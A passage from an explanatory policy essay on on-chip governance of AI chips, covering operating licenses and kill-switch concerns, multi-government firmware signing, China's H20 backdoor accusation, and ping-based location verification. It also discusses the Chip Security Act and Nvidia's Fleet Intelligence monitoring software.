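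Aarne and Petrie distinguish licenses from rules that apply to everyone. If no chip may take part in a training run above a certain size, a government can't use that rule to hurt one company without hurting many others. A license lets the issuer single out one owner, and Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could abuse this power. A manufacturer that issued licenses would have similar power over its customers and might use it in a dispute about prices or resale. Petrie's embedded off-switches, with thousands of license checks on each chip, would make the issuer's decision even harder to evade.

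Legislators could require due process before anyone disabled a chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds such a protection in the draft Chip Security Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees the beginnings of a kill switch in another part of the bill, which orders a study of ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips. Both readings can be right. A later legislature could repeal the protection, and the hardware would still be in the chips.

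### China's accusation and the loss of foreign trust

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume a few weeks earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit documents. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

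The regulator attributed its information to unnamed American AI experts, and translations of the key sentence differ. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a version in which the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. The version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* says they had revealed that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The second version could be true even if no H20 contained a working off switch.

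State-linked media took up the accusation. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) describes an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The account called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and reminded readers that they did not have to buy it. A few days later CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster for foreign audiences, suggested that American AI chips might already have features for "license locking" and "usage monitoring".

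It is unclear whether any of them drew on the CNAS report. They could easily have used it this way, because it stressed that Nvidia already sold many of the necessary features. But firmware verification and secure memory are only components from which engineers could build a license, and a chip can have both without having a license that anyone could refuse to renew.

CSIS treats the affair as an early example of a wider commercial danger. It argues that if buyers come to associate American chips with American enforcement, they will look for suppliers who seem neutral, and companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain customers without making better products. It compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying partly because of worries about American control through the plane's software. CSIS adds that Beijing has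 used earlier export controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. CSIS would prefer voluntary verification that gives trusted buyers easier access.

The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mostly analogy. CSIS says the F-35's rising cost also put buyers off, and an air force can choose among several fighters more easily than an AI company can replace the best available chips. In the H20 case, if Nvidia's denial is accurate, the company was accused without having installed any such mechanism, so leaving the mechanisms out does not guarantee trust. But installing them would make the next accusation partly true. Buyers whom export controls currently shut out might still prefer a licensed chip to none, which is the bargain CNAS had in mind when it proposed opening markets to firms that built the features.

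### Putting the rules under several governments

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to keep on-chip rules useful without giving one government control of them. They add a processor, which the 2025 papers call a guarantee processor, that handles everything passing between the AI chip and the outside world. It can sign claims about the chip's work and, if its owners or governments choose, block work that breaks a rule. The rules are in its firmware, and it accepts new firmware only with signatures from an agreed group, which could be a group of states.

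A single government, manufacturer or thief with one key could not then change the rules. The enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it, and Petrie and colleagues wanted to ensure that this could not serve as a hidden kill switch. They would keep the circuits that destroy the chip entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

The details of the signing process determine how much protection it gives. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign every change. Each has a veto, so none can impose a rule that serves only its own interests. However, this makes rulemaking slow, and the approver least worried about a risk decides whether to act on it. The alternative is to pass rules by vote. If a rule needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it alone,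 and a state with fewer could face a rule that slows down only the type of chip it uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

Vetoes cause trouble because each firmware version expires, perhaps after three months, to make users install the latest rules. If the approvers cannot agree on the next version, every chip locks down. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the controls could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. To prevent this, some approvers could be allowed to extend the current version. But if one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If two of three approvers must sign, two can extort the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions, and leave the details to further research.

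They also propose a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose firmware had expired would fall back on these rules and could still do some kinds of work, such as any computation in a small enough cluster. This would limit what the approvers could take away. The ruleset would also be hard to build, because nobody could change it to fix a flaw.

The original idea went further and had the chips themselves reject future rules that added a backdoor or forced users to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably not feasible in early versions. Programmers would have to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognize one, and get the definition right the first time. The people writing the rules would also have to agree to limit their own future power. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the original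 intent is to use the chips only for verification, with no forced updates. Governments would then get evidence about compliance but no new means of stopping anyone.

Much of the protection therefore depends on politics. Somebody has to choose the approvers, and a company at odds with its own government gains little from the signatures of foreign governments that have no interest in its case. Shared control also conflicts with CNAS's original purpose, because it suits a treaty much better than American export controls. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. If China were one of those states, it could license every chip smuggled into the country, but if it were excluded, Chinese buyers would have little reason to regard the arrangement as neutral.

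### Checking that a chip hides nothing

A foreign buyer also must believe that the chip matches its published description. CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, by Andreas Schumacher, distinguishes between assuring buyers that incoming chips are free of malicious changes and keeping outgoing chips from an adversary, which is the purpose of export control. On-chip governance abroad involves both problems, because the seller must trust that the buyer has not altered the mechanism and the buyer must trust that the seller has not hidden another one.

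Publishing the design helps, but it doesn't remove all suspicion. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard for generating random numbers. Experts could read the whole standard and still argue about the motives behind it. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states justify each design choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both and lock down if their outputs disagreed. Countries outside the blocs could then trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

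Most chip designers send their layouts to another company for manufacture, and someone there could add a hardware Trojan, a small malicious circuit, even to a sound design. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) notes that such a circuit can lie dormant until particular conditions trigger it, and that later software updates may be unable to correct or fully detect it. *T-TER* (2019) found that no single technique reliably detected or prevented the stealthiest Trojans that work by adding components.

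In April 2026 Caleb Withers, one of the three CNAS authors, returned to the subject from the buyer's side in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026). He and his coauthors trace possible attacks from design through manufacture, compare the available defenses, and conclude that no single defense is sufficient. They recommend layering several defenses, with the strictest checks for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Because manufacturers guard their processes closely, they suggest neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that keep trade secrets private.

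Taking chips apart could be one of those layers. Inspectors could calculate how many chips to sample the same way they would for tampering, but they would have to destroy each chip they examined and recognize the change among tens of billions of transistors. If the factory had altered every chip, inspectors would need only one sample, but they would still have to recognize the change in it.

The American government has the same concern about its own suppliers. According to Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, the National Security Agency published two technical reports in August 2026 on deliberate threats to custom chips during design and manufacture. One of the reports sets out practices for the first of three planned levels of assurance. Chinese buyers would need at least comparable evidence about an American chip, and would have to get it from a company and a government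 they already suspect.

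## Location verification as a test of both objections

Confirming where a chip is takes much less engineering than enforcing an operating license, and a failed check leads to an investigation instead of stopping the machine. Location verification is also the only form of on-chip governance that is both in a bill before Congress and in wide commercial use, so it offers some practical evidence on both objections.

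### How timing limits where a chip can be

In ping-based verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip at most 100t km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 km. That area includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so one reading doesn't show which country the chip is in. But it rules out Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Servers in other cities can narrow the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

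A smuggler can only add delay, so a chip can seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. A radio link through open air is about 50% faster than fiber, but even then an answer from Shenzhen would take more than 17 milliseconds. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, favors timing over GPS because GPS, though more precise, is easier to falsify. The paper also found that a software-only version looked feasible and relatively cheap.

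A fast reply shows that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it has been moved. Indirect cable routes and busy networks add delay, so a chip in Singapore might take 30 milliseconds to reply even though it hasn't moved. No reply is even harder to interpret, because the chip might be broken, disconnected from the internet for security, or on its way to China. Interpreting the results requires a list of which chips should reply and from where, so IAPS suggests combining the timing checks with a central registry.

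Location verification assumes that the reply comes from the right chip. Suppose a diverter moves a chip to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for it. If the computer has to forward each random number to Shenzhen for a signature, the added delay reveals the move. But if the diverter has extracted the chip's secret key, the computer can sign the number and answer at once. Location verification therefore still needs enough tamper resistance to make extracting the keys expensive.

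### What CSET found

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed methods of location verification in *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. They considered pings more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections, and inspections in which owners mail in their chips. They also judged pings more cost-effective than physical inspections and better able to scale as the number of chips grew. CSET's preferred system uses pings to produce leads, which inspectors then follow up.

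CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Because a chip may change hands several times, CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs and reporting when it is somewhere else. That body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. A third party certified by BIS would operate the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies could choose their own methods during a testing period, after which BIS could mandate the best one or leave the choice open.

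CSET concludes that location verification would improve enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. One is accuracy, which is about 20 miles at best according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a Tech Times account of CSET's work. A signal travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even slight network delays affect the estimate. Twenty miles is easily enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but a chip could move from an approved data center to an unapproved one nearby without raising an alarm.

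Timing also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia over the internet, the server passes every location check. Voltgrid News, again citing Tech Times, adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

Regular pings would have given investigators a much earlier lead on the 2,400 chips smuggled to China through Malaysia, by showing soon after the move that the chips had stopped responding. But the chips would have kept working, and someone would have had to follow up the lead. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. A system that produced more leads than BIS could investigate would be much less valuable than its technical accuracy suggested.

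### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers in May 2025, beginning with the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The companion bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips, using "feasible and appropriate" techniques. The drafters have since loosened it. A July 2025 revision, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several ways to comply:

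- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic certification by an American-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it still securely controls the chips;
- pings through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

An August 2025 version from the U.S. House (2025) extended the deadline to one year and still required export license holders to notify the government. In the bill as introduced, they had to report "credible information" that a chip was in an unauthorized place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. A House committee later approved a substitute text 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes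 the bill in December 2026 as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text keeps the 2025 options, an exporter could comply without adding anything to a chip.

The bill's supporters rely heavily on a clause saying that the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working, or work less well, outside a permitted area. The clause prevents officials from citing the Act as authority to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit a manufacturer from building one or a later Congress from requiring one. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, CAIS Action Fund, quotes the clause but overstates it by saying that the Act explicitly forbids such mechanisms.

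The 2025 bill calls for a study that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees as the beginnings of a kill switch. The study would also consider checks on a chip's workload, which would bring back the on-chip reporting that CNAS proposed in 2024 and renew the argument about surveillance.

The Act may become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the bill, and Beijing denounced them (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

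Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and identifies the three bills as the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not yet released the final defense package, and both chambers still had to pass it.

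### Industry doubts and Foster's account

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also objected that many data centers are air-gapped (not connected to outside networks) and that the technology needs to be validated at global scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that the bill doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

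CAIS Action Fund answers that air-gapped sites can use audits or certification. It calls the demand for validation at scale a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide that validation. It also says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia went further in private. In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said Nvidia representatives told him during technical discussions that the company could implement the Act's measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did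 not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

Foster's account is plausible, because by then Nvidia already offered software that could indicate a chip's location. But it doesn't fully answer the objection from the trade association, which speaks for many companies and was opposing a mandate. Nvidia's engineers could also be right that they can build a location check and still not know how well it would resist an operator determined to deceive it.

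### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's software began as an optional product. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated a feature that could indicate which country a chip was in (carried by The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). It would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and draw on the chips' confidential computing features. An Nvidia official said it would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services.

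That month Nvidia publicly described the product as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and said its graphics processors had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that making the service optional might limit its effect on smugglers.

The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free. A small program called an agent runs on the customer's servers and sends data to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the agent collects data on power use, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth, network connections, errors, and driver and firmware versions. It only reads data and can't change the machine's configuration. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can check what it sends.

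The hardware mainly provides attestation. Each chip signs measurements of its firmware, and another Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. These checks run daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but without signed evidence.

Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how the location check uses these signatures. This matters because the operator controls the server that runs the agent. If the timed reply must include a fresh signature from the chip, someone who has diverted the chip needs its key to fake the reply. If Nvidia times only the agent's network traffic, an operator might be able to run an altered agent or route its connection through another country.

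By early November 2026 Nvidia had begun requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data center chips.

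Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement takes effect, which chips it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent this (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

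### What the deployment shows

The 100,000 chips are good evidence that a company can collect this kind of data at scale, which weakens the claim that the technology is untested. But almost all of this experience comes from customers who chose the software, often to find overheating or underused machines, and who had no reason to fake their location. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and buyers of smuggled chips were unlikely to install a voluntary monitoring program.

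The neocloud requirement will be a harder test because it may cover companies that have something to hide. Its results will be difficult to interpret unless Nvidia or BIS follows up suspicious readings with inspections, since a successful deception looks the same as an honest report. An independent operator would also make the results easier to trust. Nvidia runs the servers and profits from the sales that an alarm might stop, and CSET wanted a third party in order to avoid this sort of conflict of interest.

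Fleet Intelligence also supports the claim that a location check doesn't need an off switch. According to Tom's Hardware, if the software showed Nvidia that chips had reached China, the company couldn't use it to disable them. An attacker who broke into the service could learn a lot about customers' data centers but would have no built-in command to stop their chips. The agent still runs on valuable machines, and a flaw in it could give an attacker a way into them.

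The record on surveillance is less reassuring. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than location because Nvidia designed it to help customers manage their equipment. CAIS Action Fund, which defends the Act, says companies already gather more invasive data than a location check would, and concedes that patterns in power use could reveal when a developer is training a model. A regulator that wanted only the location could ask for much less, but a provider required to run Fleet Intelligence may have to send Nvidia the rest of the data unless Nvidia offers a narrower version.

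Less than a year after describing the software as opt-in, Nvidia announced that some customers would have to use it. Fleet Intelligence still can't disable a chip, so the requirement doesn't contradict Reber's opposition to kill switches, but it is in some tension with his defense of phone tracking as optional. It also gives critics a recent example of a voluntary feature becoming a condition of doing business without any change to the hardware.

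Little evidence exists so far on whether foreign buyers will accept the monitoring. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, worried that new US export rules would slow business with honest customers. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval for chips. CNAS proposed a similar bargain, in which chipmakers add security features in return for access to markets. One reseller's view is weak evidence of how governments or large companies that could consider a non-American supplier would respond, and China's reaction to the H20 suggests that some buyers would be much harder to persuade.

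### From locating chips to licensing them

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require licenses to operate advanced chips and a license check before a chip could connect. This would revive the operating license that CNAS proposed in 2024 and go well beyond the Chip Security Act, whose drafters deliberately avoided requiring a kill switch.

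Experience with Fleet Intelligence is a poor guide to how such a license would perform. A smuggler can ignore a location check and still have a working chip, but would have to defeat a license before the chip was of much use. Smugglers would therefore try harder to break the license, and Fleet Intelligence has no security module on which to test such attacks.

Mistakes would also do more harm if chips needed a license before they could connect. If each of 100,000 chips wrongly failed a check once a year, there would be about 274 failures a day. With location verification, each failure would give operators a query to answer, but with licensing it would put a chip out of service until someone corrected the error. Because Nvidia's software can't stop a chip, its use so far provides no evidence of how a government or manufacturer would behave once it could refuse a customer permission to compute.
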